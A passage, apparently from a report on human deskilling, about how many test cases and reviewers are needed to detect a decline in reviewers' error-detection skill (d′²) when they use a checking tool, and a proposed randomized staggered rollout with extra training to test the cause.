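The main difficulty is testing enough cases. In the example, reviewers with the intermediate checker have a *d′*² of 2.71 during an outage. A test with 100 flawed and 100 sound cases measures this with a standard error of about 0.8, which is precise enough to show that they fall well short of the 8.56 needed to catch 90 percent of errors. But such a test could easily miss the 0.37 they would lose in a period without practice or training. For the average loss to be twice its standard error, an organisation would need to test about 37 reviewers before and after the period, assuming that they all lose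 skill at a similar rate.

Repeated tests can show a decline in skill but, like the Polish colonoscopy study, cannot show that the tool caused it. Gan and Gan propose giving a checking tool to teams at different times, in random order, and regularly testing everyone without it. Some teams, chosen in a second random draw, would also get extra training. If those teams kept their skill while the others lost it, the organisation would know that training could replace the practice the tool had removed.
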